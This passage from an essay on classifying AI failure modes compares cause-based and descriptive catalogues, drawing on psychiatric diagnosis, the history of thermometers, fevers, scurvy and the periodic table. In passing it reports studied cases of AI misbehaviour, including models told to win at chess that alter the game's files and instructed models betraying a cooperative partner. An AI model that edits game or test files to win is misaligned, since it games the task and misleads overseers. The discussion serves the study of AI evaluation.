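A companion paper, Jeong's *M-CARE* (2026), sets out a standard format for case reports and applies it to 20 cases. It also uses the example of hallucination, which may occur in one model because its training data contained errors and in another because its instructions call for an answer even when it lacks the information. Jeong calls the trained model the Core and its surroundings, including its instructions, the Shell. The aim is to classify each case by where its cause lies, so that developers know whether to retrain the model or rewrite the instructions.

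The cases fall into five categories. The first refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model by rewarding it for answers people rate highly.

| Category | Cases | Proposed common cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF Performance Artifacts | 7 | Training rewards the appearance of competence | An agent never asks about ambiguous instructions |
| Shell-Core Override Pathology | 4 | Instructions override trained tendencies | Competitive instructions make a cooperative model betray its partner |
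| Context and Memory Conditions | 2 | The model misjudges what it knows or remembers | An agent stays confident as it loses track of earlier material |
| Core Identity and Plasticity | 3 | Models differ in how easily their behaviour changes | A model behaves very differently in English and Korean |
| Stress, Methodology, and Boundary Conditions | 5 | None | Models told to win at chess alter the game's files |

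The counts add up to 21 because one case belongs to two categories. The last category groups edge cases and lessons about method, so it is not a causal category.

Jeong grades the evidence for each case on four levels. Eight cases are at level 1, which covers anecdotes and self-reports. Eleven are at level 2, structured observation with partial controls. One is at level 3, a controlled experiment that changes a single variable. None has reached level 4, which requires another research group to replicate the experiment.

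In the level 3 case, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Without special instructions, they cooperated about 95 per cent of the time over ten matches. In another ten matches, Jeong told one copy to be aggressive and the other never to lose, and cooperation fell to about 20 per cent. Since only the instructions changed, this is good evidence that they triggered the drop, but the internal mechanism remains unknown.

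Jeong then ranks five games by how strongly instructions affected play, from 0.75 for the prisoner's dilemma to 0.10 for chess. The lower part of this ranking is doubtful. In Avalon, Codenames and chess, the measured changes were 0.22, 0.22 and 0.24, which Jeong rescaled to 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10. The order of these three games therefore comes from the rescaling. Jeong cautions that the measures differ between games and that the distances between the scores mean little, but describes the ranking as robust.

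The RLHF category is named after a cause that its evidence does not establish. Five of its seven cases are self-reports from one agent, Hazel_OC, on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. In one of them, the agent counted 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days and reported that it had asked no clarifying questions and had been right 54 per cent of the time. The pattern is worth recording, but attributing it to RLHF is a claim about training, and nobody compared the agent with a version that had not gone through RLHF.

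The remedy doesn't fit the diagnosis well either. According to *M-CARE*, a problem that originates in the trained model needs retraining, and new instructions can at best relieve it. Yet after somebody added an instruction to ask for clarification, the agent reported no rework from misunderstandings over the next ten days. Jeong concluded that new instructions readily treat the condition. The instruction may have only masked a trained habit, or the original instructions may have been the problem, in which case the agent belongs in a different category.

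Jeong has already revised one explanation of this kind. The cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma had looked like a product of RLHF, but in later tests two small models from different developers cooperated in every round, while a third, Llama 3.1 8B, achieved mutual cooperation in only 52.8 per cent of rounds. Jeong now says that RLHF is not the whole explanation and proposes comparing the same models before and after RLHF. That comparison would also test whether RLHF caused the seven cases in the RLHF category.

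Classifying by mechanism has not stopped the categories from multiplying, either. Jeong acknowledges that four separately named conditions found in Hazel_OC may be aspects of a single one. Observing other agents would help settle this, because distinct conditions should sometimes occur without the others.

### Stating causal assumptions in benchmarks

A less ambitious proposal is to make causal guesses explicit before knowing whether they are right. Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025), in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, ask benchmark designers to draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each supposed cause to its effects. The paper offers three templates. In confounding, a known third factor influences both the feature under study and the result. In mediation, one factor affects the result through another. In a spurious correlation, two things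 occur together because of an outside factor that researchers usually have not identified.

Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that language models did better on arithmetic questions containing numbers that were common in their training data. In one example, Leeb and colleagues imagine a second team that tests multiplication without looking at the training data. This team would find that models make more errors with some numbers than with others, and might conclude that those numbers have a property called "difficulty". The label would predict the same model's errors quite well, but it would hide the suspected cause and could mislead anyone who applied it to a model trained on different data.

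A causal graph would at least show the missing factor as something to investigate, but it could also overstate the evidence. Razeghi and colleagues found only a correlation, which doesn't justify an arrow from frequency to accuracy. Leeb and colleagues draw an alternative graph in which some unknown factor affects both, and they argue that an imperfect graph is still useful if it makes assumptions clear enough for others to test.

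Another of their examples shows a limit of any catalogue built only from failures. A user who sounds like a gangster wants to collect $10,000 in protection money, at $800 a stop with ten minutes between stops, and asks whether he can finish between half past four and seven. He can, since 13 stops take a little over two hours. The chatbot also said yes, but it calculated that the job would take three hours and 20 minutes, in which case he would finish well after seven. A benchmark that checks only final answers would count this as a success, so the faulty reasoning would never enter the catalogue.

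### When the causal theory is wrong

The main objection to all these proposals is that a classification built on a wrong theory can be worse than a neutral one. Follette and Houts accept that this happened in psychiatry. Psychoanalytic theory, which shaped the manual before 1980, failed as a basis for scientific classification because its supporters appealed to authority and had not stated it in a testable form. But Follette and Houts think psychiatry should have replaced the bad theory instead of removing all theory.

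In 1980 it was far from clear what the replacement should be. Saxe and colleagues describe three prominent theories of depression from the period. In the first, the cause was weak signalling by the brain chemicals norepinephrine and serotonin. In the second it was unconscious anger over losses, and in the third it was negative beliefs about oneself and the world. They also list many later theories and say that the field still has no consensus. If DSM-III had adopted any of the three, psychiatrists would have lost the common ground that Klerman valued.

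Suppose a catalogue renamed all the errors in the invented hallucination example "retrieval failures". A developer working on model B would expect the retrieval fix to remove 90 errors, but it would remove only 18. The neutral label "hallucination" gives no guidance about which fix to try, but it doesn't suggest the wrong one. A wrong causal name may also be harder to correct later, because researchers who believe it have little reason to look for other causes.

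Saxe and colleagues warn against waiting for incontrovertible evidence, because causal knowledge builds up gradually over many studies. That is a good reason to investigate causes early but a weaker reason to build them into the definitions, since researchers can test a causal hypothesis about a category without naming the category after it.

Follette and Houts propose guarding against error by letting several theories compete, each with its own classification. They recognise that the competing theories would need some common measures of success, such as how well treatments work and what they cost. Rival classifications of AI failures by cause would also need common measures. Their supporters could predict which repairs will remove which failures in the same set of traces, but to find out who was right, they would first have to agree on what counts as a failure, regardless of its cause.

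## The case for revising categories and causal theories together

On the third position, evaluators revise their categories of failure and their causal theories as they go. They can draw up categories before they know the causes, and look for causes before they finish describing the failures.

### Hempel's two stages

Follette and Houts borrowed their standard of progress from Carl Hempel, who described how sciences move from description to theory at a 1959 conference on psychiatric research. At the time, doctors in different countries used diagnostic terms so differently that researchers struggled to compare studies, and the conference's organiser hoped for a more uniform vocabulary.

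*The Myth of Hempel and the DSM-III*, by Cooper and Blashfield, summarises Hempel's paper, in which he says that a science begins with a "natural history" stage, when scientists describe what they observe. To do this consistently, they need public criteria that any investigator can apply to any case. For example, a mineral that scratches another is classed as the harder one. In the later theoretical stage, scientists explain what they observe by things they cannot see directly, such as molecular structures. New concepts develop alongside new laws and theories, so classes based on observable features tend to give way to classes based on theory.

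Many writers have claimed that this paper inspired DSM-III, among them Allen Frances, who chaired the task force for the manual's fourth edition. Cooper and Blashfield conclude that this is a myth. Psychologists had been discussing definitions of this kind since the 1930s, and Hempel thought the manual then in use showed that psychiatry was already moving towards theoretical classification. He did not attack it for containing theory. DSM-III resembles only the first of Hempel's stages, so its record is not a test of the whole scheme.

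Hempel described a tendency, but that doesn't explain how scientists can tell whether a revised classification is better when they have only their existing, imperfect knowledge to judge it by.

### Measuring temperature without a thermometer

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang studied this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Suppose nobody has a thermometer, and an inventor wants to make one from a tube of mercury. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, the inventor would have to compare its volume with its true temperature, which requires a thermometer.

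People first judged hot and cold by their own senses. They trusted crude instruments because the readings mostly matched what they felt, rising near a fire and falling in snow. Then they used the instruments to correct their senses. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives a single reading, and people came to trust it over their hands.

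Scientists then used better instruments to correct the crude ones. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler retells this part of Chang's history in *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology* (2009). Robert Fludd's air thermometer of 1638 relied on the assumption, untestable at the time, that air expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature. Over the next two centuries, scientists compared thermometers that used air, alcohol, mercury and even clay. They also needed fixed points for their scales. *Inventing Temperature*, The Roots of Progress' review of Chang's book, points out that they had to find something that was always at the same temperature before they had a thermometer to check it with. They settled on freezing and boiling water, and then had to do extensive research on how water freezes and boils.

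In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers without knowing the true temperature by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers were more consistent. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that this was not a final proof, because someone could always vary another feature of the instrument. Experimenters had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on. Regnault's test has the same limit as Cohen's kappa, since instruments can agree and all be wrong, but it did rule out some candidates.

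Scientists made much of this progress while wrongly believing that heat was a fluid called caloric. A better theory became useful later. In 1848 William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on the behaviour of any one substance. Physicists later used this approach to calculate small corrections to the air thermometer. Thomson had drawn on Regnault's measurements, so the theory used to correct thermometers depended on thermometer data.

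Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage has to lead to a somewhat better one, but scientists do not have to justify every step from secure foundations.

### Kendler's argument that success is certain

Kendler turned to epistemic iteration because so much in psychiatric diagnosis is an accident of history. One example is the prominence of certain hallucinations, such as voices that comment on what the patient is doing, in the American criteria for schizophrenia. Psychiatrists in Heidelberg had emphasised these symptoms in the 1930s. One of them, Willy Mayer-Gross, fled the Nazis to London and taught their view there. That view influenced a British diagnostic interview, and the American psychiatrist Robert Spitzer was impressed by how consistently interviewers could assess the symptoms. The criteria might have been different if any of these events had gone differently.

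Kendler argues that psychiatrists need not worry too much about such accidents, provided they change a diagnosis only when agreed validators show that the new version performs better. In his view, they are then sure to succeed eventually, wherever they start: "as long as every iteration improves on its predecessor, the logic is relentless".

The idea comes from mathematics. You can approximate the square root of 2 by starting with any positive guess *x* and repeatedly replacing it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. A first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. A first guess of 10 leads to 5.1, 2.75, 1.74 and 1.44, and soon reaches 1.4142 as well.

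But the same rule starting from −1 leads to −1.4142, which is also a solution of *x*² = 2, so even here the starting point determines the answer. A catalogue can also improve with every revision and never become fully accurate. If its accuracy rises from 60 per cent to 70, then 75, then 77.5, with each gain half the one before, it never reaches 80 per cent.

Kendler similarly concedes in a footnote to his essay that if the present system of diagnosis is radically wrong, iteration will not fix it and psychiatry will need a revolution. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that success is certain from any starting point.

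### How improving revisions can fail

Revisions can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse but a larger one would make them better. For example, the label "hallucination" covers both errors from missing documents and errors from guessing. Raters might apply the single label with a kappa of 0.85, but reach only 0.70 when they first try to separate the two kinds. A team that accepts only changes that raise agreement would then reject the split, even though it would help later, once raters had practised and developers had a fix for each kind of error. Michels feared that psychiatry would have lost the concept of schizophrenia in this way.

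*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) describes a related problem in AI research, where the design of benchmarks determines what researchers can recognise as progress. Its main example is a proposal for autonomous learning that departs from the dominant approach in its architecture but reintroduces that approach's assumptions in its proposed evaluation.

Revisions can also change direction, because whether a revised category counts as better depends on which validators are used to judge it. Solomon (2022), in *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories*, traces how psychiatry's list of validators grew from five types of evidence in 1970 to eight in 1980 and eleven by 2019. The latest list marks six as high priority but does not specify how much more they count. Validators can conflict. For schizotypal personality disorder, family studies support a narrower definition than clinical symptoms do.

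Even a fixed set of validators does not prevent revisions from going in circles. Suppose three versions of a failure catalogue rank as follows:

| Version | Agreement between raters | Prediction of new cases | Help with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A team starts with version A and adopts any version that beats the current one on two of the three tests. It replaces A with C, which is better for prediction and repair. It then replaces C with B, which is better for agreement and prediction. Finally, it replaces B with A, which is better for agreement and repair. Each revision is an improvement by the team's rule, but after three revisions the team is back to its original catalogue. It could avoid this by giving each test a fixed weight and requiring a higher total score. However, Solomon points out that psychiatrists have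 no agreed procedure for combining their validators. Choosing weights also partly involves deciding what the classification is for.

Kendler anticipated some of this in 2009, arguing that if rival schools took turns rewriting the manual to suit their own theories, it would swing widely and make no net progress. Kendler hoped instead for "wobbly iterations", in which modest shifts of emphasis slow progress without preventing it.

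Thermometry had a further advantage, because water did not change its boiling point in response to the thermometer. Laimann, in *Capricious Kinds*, discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's account of "interactive kinds", whose members are affected by how others classify them, as people may be by a diagnosis. AI failures can change more directly, because developers who read a failure catalogue may train their next model to avoid the failures in it, so a category may become outdated partly because it was useful.

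Kendler later took a humbler position, allowing in a 2012 chapter for optimism about some diagnoses and pessimism about others (reported in Stegenga 2013, *Review of Kendler & Parnas (eds.) Philosophical Issues in Psychiatry II*). Kenneth Schaffner, who commented on the chapter, objected that Chang had not meant gradual progress towards a fixed truth. For Chang, truth is "a destination that is only created by the approach itself".

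In *Toward a limited realism for psychiatric nosology*, Kendler (2014) lists 12 abandoned diagnoses, including monomania and hysteria, and argues that psychiatrists cannot assume their current categories will last. He recalls the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche, who in 1912 cynically compared classifying mental disorders to pouring liquid from one set of bottles into another and believing each time that the division had improved. Kendler is more confident about mental illness in general (the liquid) than about any particular set of categories (the bottles).

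Kendler now proposes to judge a diagnosis by how many established findings it connects with, and how strongly. A diagnosis can improve by this standard without being final. But Kendler accepts that there may be no single classification that connects best with every kind of finding. Psychiatrists would then have to decide which connections they value most. The standard therefore doesn't guarantee a single correct endpoint, but psychiatrists could still make steady progress towards a chosen purpose.

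### Why interpretability needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers need to study behaviour in varied settings to know what an internal state explains. If they are right, interpretability may not let researchers find causes without first going through many rounds of revising behavioural categories. They are responding to work on "propositional interpretability", which interprets AI systems in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and desires. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this project is important.

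Researchers looking for beliefs inside a language model often start from a list of typical features of beliefs: they are mostly true, fit together, cover many subjects and guide behaviour. They then train a probe on the model's activations for statements labelled true or false. If the probe classifies new statements correctly, they infer that the model represents truth.

Friedman and Duede reply that other internal states could produce the same result. Experts widely believe most of the true statements in such a dataset, so the probe may have picked up expert opinion instead of truth, which is Goodman's puzzle about "grue" again. One earlier classifier, trained on affirmative statements, failed to generalise to negated ones.

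The model might also accept a statement without believing it, as a defence lawyer may treat a client as innocent during a trial. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Belief should respond to new evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance can change with the practical stakes. Fitting a probe to one set of labelled sentences does not test for this difference.

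Friedman and Duede borrow two examples from a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. In the first, someone who studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover that flight exists. The second is about weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. When two fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists first mapped this response with signals that covered the whole fish. By watching the fish catch prey, they learned that such broad signals were mostly communication, while prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

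Epistemic iteration needs to work in both directions. A better description of behaviour can lead to the discovery of a mechanism, as the fish example shows, and the discovery of a cause can change the categories, as it did with OpenAI's creature words.

Friedman and Duede don't reject interpretability, but they doubt that it will play the largest part. Their objection is strongest against probes that only read a model's activations. It is weaker against experiments that alter an internal state and observe what the model does, because these already test behaviour. Even so, a result from one setting still needs checking in others. For this, they recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They accept that even a well-tested finding may not hold in a new context.

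### What a failure catalogue would have to keep

To revise a failure catalogue in this way, its maintainers would have to choose validators and state how much each one counts before they compare versions. They might use agreement among newly recruited raters, how well the categories predict failures in systems they had set aside, and the success of repairs based on the categories. They could add a validator later, but they would need to score the old version on it too. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the catalogue had improved or the standard had changed.

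They would also need to record every split and merge and the reason for it. Solomon recommends this kind of institutional memory for psychiatry, so that committees can properly reconsider a decision when new evidence appears. Someone who wants to reverse one of MAST's merges, for example, needs to know whether the annotators had evidence of a shared cause or just found two modes hard to tell apart.

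Finally, they would have to keep old cases and relabel them after each revision. Suppose a catalogue's first version finds verification failures in 30 of 100 old traces, and its second version finds them in 45 of 100 new traces. The systems may have become worse at checking their work, or the new definition may be broader. If raters apply the new definition to the old traces and find 42 failures, the definition accounts for 12 of the 15 extra cases, and the other 3 may reflect a change in the systems. Researchers used the same method to compare schizophrenia diagnoses in New York and London.

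According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), benchmark designers need to understand existing failure modes to judge whether a proposed benchmark is appropriate. When researchers redefine a failure mode, a benchmark built around the old definition may no longer measure what its users think it does.

### When developers replace the model

Thermometer makers had two centuries to work on a quantity that stayed the same, but AI developers often replace a model within months, perhaps before anyone has finished testing a new set of categories on it. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) hypothesizes that AI systems have stable underlying attributes that researchers can measure. If those attributes do not persist from one model to the next, each revision of the categories may improve them only for a model that people have stopped using. Friedman and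 Duede count a change to a model's trained weights as a change of context, so on their view evaluators cannot assume that findings about one model apply to its successor.

However, developers rarely replace everything at once, and may reuse training data, rewards and the software around the model. GPT-5.5 had no Nerdy personality but still used creature words, so a category based on that trigger would have missed them, while one based on the training that had spread the habit would have included them. How long a causal category stays useful therefore depends partly on which level of cause it refers to. Some interpretability researchers hope that categories based on mechanisms will last longest. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* attributes to Leo Gao the view that deeper mechanistic understanding will generalise as models change, but describes this as a long-term bet.

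Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so scientists who wanted to measure lower temperatures needed a thermometer that used another substance. They could connect the two scales by using both thermometers over a range where both worked. Evaluators can similarly run the old and new models on the same tasks and label all the traces with the same definitions. They can then see which categories still apply, and try the same repairs on both models.

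This requires access to the old model. If its developer withdraws it first, evaluators can still relabel its saved traces, but they cannot change a prompt and run it again to test new ideas about what caused its failures. Rapid replacement damages epistemic iteration most when developers leave no period in which outsiders can run both models.

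## How classification without causes fared in medicine and natural science

Thermometers improved for two centuries, though scientists held a mistaken theory of heat for much of that time. People have also sorted diseases, plants, elements and stars without knowing what made them differ. Some of these classifications were of little use, while others led to predictions that later measurements closely confirmed.

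### Eighteenth-century lists of symptoms

The French physician François Boissier de Sauvages published his first classification of diseases in 1731, using the methods of botanists. The 1763 version, *Nosologia methodica sistens morborum classes, genera et species*, divided diseases into 10 classes, 295 genera and 2,400 species. *Histoire de la Medecine depuis son Origine jusqu'au XIX. Siecle* reports that doctors who examined it calmly found that it confused diagnosis, because no well-defined and constant symptoms separated so many categories.

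Later authors shortened the list. *A Physiological System of Nosology; with a Corrected and Simplified Nomenclature* reports that the Scottish physician William Cullen, whose version appeared in 1769, reduced Sauvages's ten classes to four and his 315 genera to 151. In 1798, Philippe Pinel used only 84 genera. Cullen's definitions were clearer and his symptoms less variable, so doctors probably agreed more often about which label to use. But this was not consolidation in the sense of fewer categories that explain more, because nobody had discovered that two of the old genera had the same cause.

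A better list of diseases could not have done much for patients at the time, because a diagnosis helps with treatment only when different diagnoses lead to different treatments. For much of the nineteenth century, doctors relied on general treatments such as bleeding, and on drugs they valued for producing visible reactions such as vomiting (Mulinari, 2014, *The specificity triad*).

These lists are also a poor test of pure description, because Sauvages and Cullen both included causes in them. *The essentialism of early modern psychiatric nosology* (van den Berg, 2023) shows that Sauvages defined delirium as a disturbance of the mind caused by a defect of the brain, and classed mania caused by migraine as a separate species. Cullen saw the danger of defining diseases by their supposed causes. Sauvages had collected ten or twelve such definitions of pleurisy, and Cullen observed that doctors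 of his day would reject all of them. He told students in his lectures to define diseases by observable symptoms alone, but in his book he allowed causes that were "sufficiently certain", and elsewhere he attributed mania to excessive excitement of the brain.

Classifying diseases strictly by symptoms made it hard to place complaints that looked different but were plainly related. *Book Reviews* quotes a treatise on fevers by a Dr Wilson, who thought symptoms were the only accurate basis for classification but admitted that such cases left him at a loss. Chronic rheumatism, for example, did not fit Cullen's definition of an inflammatory disease, but Cullen still classed it as one, next to acute rheumatism, with which it was closely connected.

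### Separating typhoid from typhus

Typhus and typhoid both cause a long fever, often with a rash and stupor, and many doctors in the early nineteenth century thought they were one disease. The American physician W. W. Gerhard compared them in *Typhus Fever in Philadelphia in 1836*, after typhus reached the city. Typhoid damaged Peyer's glands, patches of tissue in the small intestine. Gerhard examined these glands in about 70 patients who had died of typhus or another fever, and found damage in only one, where it was slight.

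Besides the glands, Gerhard used the rash, the order of symptoms and contagiousness to tell typhus from typhoid. Of the 36 white patients he checked for the typhus rash, 32 had it, and its flat, dark spots differed from the raised, rose-coloured spots of typhoid. Typhus was as contagious as smallpox, while typhoid usually did not seem contagious. His rule was to recognise a distinct disease when a series of signs occurred together in a large majority of cases, even if some patients lacked one or two of them. By this rule, only two or three cases in 300 were hard to classify.

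Others were not convinced that typhus and typhoid were separate diseases. An 1841 review of *Essay on the Sources and Mode of Propagation of the Continued Fevers* objected that the two fevers looked almost identical in living patients, and that British doctors had never autopsied fifty typhus patients in a row without finding a diseased intestine. *Typhus and Typhoid Fevers* argued that damage to the glands was an effect of the illness and occurred in several fevers. But the British autopsies could not settle the matter, because if doctors called both diseases typhus, some of their typhus patients would have the lesions of typhoid.

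William Jenner, a London pathologist, found evidence that did not depend on the glands. In *On the Identity or Non-Identity of Typhoid Fever, Typhus Fever*, he reported looking for houses that had sent two or more patients to the London Fever Hospital. If typhoid and typhus had the same cause, patients from the same house should often have had different fevers.

| | 1848 | 1849 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the typhus rash | 390 | 143 |
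| Patients with the typhoid rash | 118 | 118 |
| Houses sending only typhus | 33 | 18 |
| Houses sending only typhoid | 4 | 4 |
| Houses sending both | 1 | 0 |

If the type of fever were a matter of chance and *p* were the share of patients with typhoid, two patients from the same house would have different fevers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), or about 36 per cent for 1848 and 50 per cent for 1849. About 24 of the 60 houses would then be expected to send patients with different fevers, but only one did. Jenner had reason to think that even those two patients had caught their fevers in different places.

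A critic could still say that the two fevers were one disease, which foul air or another local condition turned into one form or the other. Jenner replied that he had visited the houses and seen no such difference in their conditions. Patients with the two fevers also often lay side by side in the same ward, and each kept the symptoms of their own fever.

Gerhard and Jenner distinguished typhus from typhoid decades before anyone had seen the bacteria responsible. Robert Koch identified the first specific bacterial cause of a disease, anthrax, in 1876, and researchers found the typhoid bacterium in 1880 and the typhus one in the 1910s. The distinction allowed doctors to look for two sources of infection instead of one, though it did not give them a cure. William Budd later traced typhoid to sewage and contaminated water. Gerhard and Jenner did have some causal knowledge, though. They knew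 that typhus passed from person to person, and Jenner designed his tables to find out whether the two diseases had different causes.

### AIDS before the virus

In June 1981, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) reported that five young gay men in Los Angeles had a pneumonia that in the United States occurred almost only in people with severely weakened immune systems. The CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981) raised several possible explanations. One was cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can temporarily disturb immunity, because all five men had signs of infection with it. Others were something in the way gay men lived, or a disease they caught through sex.

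A CDC task force began by writing a case definition, which doctors in other countries soon adopted. It covered people under 60 with a cancer called Kaposi's sarcoma, and people with life-threatening infections that healthy immune systems resist, if their weak immunity had no known cause. The definition did not mention sexuality. This mattered because some researchers at first called the condition "gay-related immune deficiency", and anyone who took that name literally would have left out the cases that revealed the other routes of transmission.

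The CDC soon recorded those cases of AIDS in people who injected drugs, in women whose partners had AIDS or belonged to a high-risk group, and in 11 people with haemophilia, who depended on products made from donated blood. One infant fell ill months after receiving platelets from a man who turned out to have AIDS. The cases followed the same pattern as hepatitis B, which spreads through sex and blood. No health worker was known to have caught AIDS from a patient, which was evidence against spread through casual contact.

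In March 1983, 21 months after the first report, US health agencies issued advice based on this evidence. CDC's *Prevention of Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* states that the cause was still unknown. The agencies advised people to avoid sex with anyone known or suspected to have AIDS, and asked members of high-risk groups not to give blood.

As with lithium, this was causal knowledge without a known mechanism. The advice was based on the assumption that changing who gave blood would change who fell ill, but nobody knew what the infectious agent was or how it destroyed immunity. The case definition helped because epidemiologists used it to find out how the disease spread.

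Not knowing the agent also caused problems, as CDC acknowledged. There was no test for infection, and people seemed able to pass it on before they had symptoms, so the request not to give blood had to cover whole groups, including many people who posed little risk. Haitian immigrants were one of those groups, although CDC admitted in the same document that very little was known about why Haitians got AIDS. Virologists first described the virus later in 1983, and by January 1985 the government was issuing advice on testing donated blood, in CDC's *Provisional Public Health Service Inter-Agency Recommendations for Screening Donated Blood and Plasma* (1985). By 1996, screening and the exclusion of some donors had almost ended transmission through blood in the United States. Knowing the virus also made it possible to develop drugs that target it.

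### How the navy lost its cure for scurvy

Scurvy, a deficiency of vitamin C, causes weakness, bleeding gums and eventually death, and it was common on long voyages. In May 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind tested six treatments on board HMS *Salisbury*, each on two sick sailors. According to the James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?*, he chose 12 men whose cases were as similar as possible, kept them in the same quarters and fed them the same basic diet. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best, and one was fit for duty after six days.

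The trial may not have happened quite as Lind described it. Sutton (2003) found that the ship's muster roll recorded almost no sickness until it returned to Plymouth in June, although officials may have discouraged captains from reporting sickness. Lind believed that scurvy had many causes, including foul air and lack of exercise, and he never clearly told the navy to use citrus juice. To preserve the juice, he concentrated it by a method that destroyed nearly all its vitamin C.

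The British navy eventually adopted the remedy anyway. In 1795, the physician Gilbert Blane persuaded the Admiralty to order three-quarters of an ounce of lemon juice a day for every sailor, according to Hektoen International. Fifty years later, a review of *Observations on Scurvy, Especially with Reference to Its Pathological Anatomy* reported that scurvy had practically ceased in the navy since then.

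In the second half of the nineteenth century, the navy replaced lemons with West Indian limes. Sailors had long called lemon juice "lime juice", so the name of the ration stayed the same. In *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons*, Chick and colleagues (1918) tested both juices on animals and found that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless. They also compared two Arctic expeditions. The crew of the *Investigator*, which sailed in 1850 with lemon juice, stayed almost free of scurvy for two hard years. The crews of the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, which took lime juice in 1875, had suffered badly from it by the end of their first winter.

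Few people drew the right conclusion at the time. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, an 1859 review of a book by the *Investigator*'s surgeon, credited the crew's health to dry decks, flannel underclothes, sea-bathing and cheerfulness, and recommended a band to keep the crew cheerful. On another polar voyage, lime juice helped one patient but not another. *Addenda to the Report of a Case of Scurvy* suggested that it hadn't worked for the second man because he was too anxious about his family.

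By 1900, some doctors had given up on lime juice. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) reports a theory that scurvy was a slow poisoning by tainted meat. The explorer Frederick Jackson and the physician Vaughan Harley pointed out that Arctic peoples who lived on fresh meat did not get scurvy, while the crews of 1875, who drank lime juice, did. Jackson and Harley fed monkeys tinned meat, and those whose meat had gone sour fell ill. A third group, given sour meat and a daily apple or banana, fell ill less severely. The evidence fitted the theory well enough, but it also fits vitamin C deficiency, because fresh meat contains some vitamin C and apples and bananas contain rather little.

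The mistake affected Robert Falcon Scott's expedition to Antarctica. As the expedition prepared to leave in 1901, its organisers rejected salt meat as too dangerous and worried about poisons in the tins, as Armston-Sheret (2024) describes in *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*. Scurvy broke out on the expedition the following year. *Scurvy among the Troops* (1900) describes another theory of the period, which blamed an excess of mineral acids in food.

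Doctors had little trouble recognising severe scurvy, but they struggled to classify the remedy. They grouped lemons with limes because both were sour citrus fruits, and nobody knew which property cured scurvy. Lind's trial suggested that it was not the acid. He reported that sulphuric acid did little for his patients except clean their mouths, and the men who drank vinegar did no better. But the only way to measure the strength of a batch of juice was to wait months to see whether sailors fell ill. Because steamships had shortened most voyages and diets had improved, the navy could carry a useless juice for years without noticing.

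Researchers could finally test the question once they had an animal that gets scurvy easily. *Scurvy* recounts that, from 1907, the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich produced the disease in guinea pigs by feeding them only grain or bread. They could prevent it with cabbage, carrots or lemon juice, and showed that drying or boiling the food weakened the effect. Even here, the causal test came before anyone knew the active substance or how it worked.

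### Plants from Cesalpino to Darwin

Early botanists classified plants by whichever feature they believed was essential. Andrea Cesalpino chose the fruit in 1583, while others chose the flower or the division into trees, shrubs and herbs. Each system was consistent in itself, but the systems disagreed badly with one another, and nobody had a way to decide between them. In the late seventeenth century, the English naturalist John Ray asked whether a whale belongs with horses and cows, since its blood is warm, or with fish. The answer depends on which feature counts most, and according to Kendler, Ray concluded that no expert could know this in advance. Ray proposed using many features together.

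Carl Linnaeus based his 1735 system mainly on the number and arrangement of the stamens, the male parts of the flower. Travellers could easily and quickly identify new plants with it, but it grouped sage, which has two stamens, with lilac instead of mint. Linnaeus knew that such a system was artificial and hoped for a natural one. In 1763 the French botanist Michel Adanson took up Ray's approach. He compared plants across all their structures, formed provisional groups, and only then judged which features mattered most in each.

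Biologists kept many of the plant families that botanists had recognised in this way after Charles Darwin argued in 1859 that related species share ancestors. Shared ancestry explained why so many features varied together. But biologists have had to break up other groups, such as the figwort family, which botanists split after DNA comparisons showed that its members, although they looked alike, were not each other's closest relatives.

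Naturalists before Darwin had some causal knowledge of descent, since they knew that plants grow from the seed of similar plants. Ray used this to decide which differences separated species. He put two forms in one species if both could grow from the seed of the same plant, however different they looked.

### Predicting an element

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869. He arranged the known elements by atomic weight, so that elements with similar chemistry recurred at intervals and fell into groups. He left gaps where no known element fitted, and in 1871 he predicted the properties of some of the missing elements from their neighbours. One gap lay between silicon, with an atomic weight of about 28, and tin, with an atomic weight of about 118. The average of the two is 73, and Mendeleev predicted 72 for the missing element. The German chemist Clemens Winkler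 discovered it in 1886 and named it germanium.

| Property | Mendeleev's prediction, 1871 | Winkler's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.3 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.47 |
| Density of the oxide (g/cm³) | 4.7 | 4.70 |
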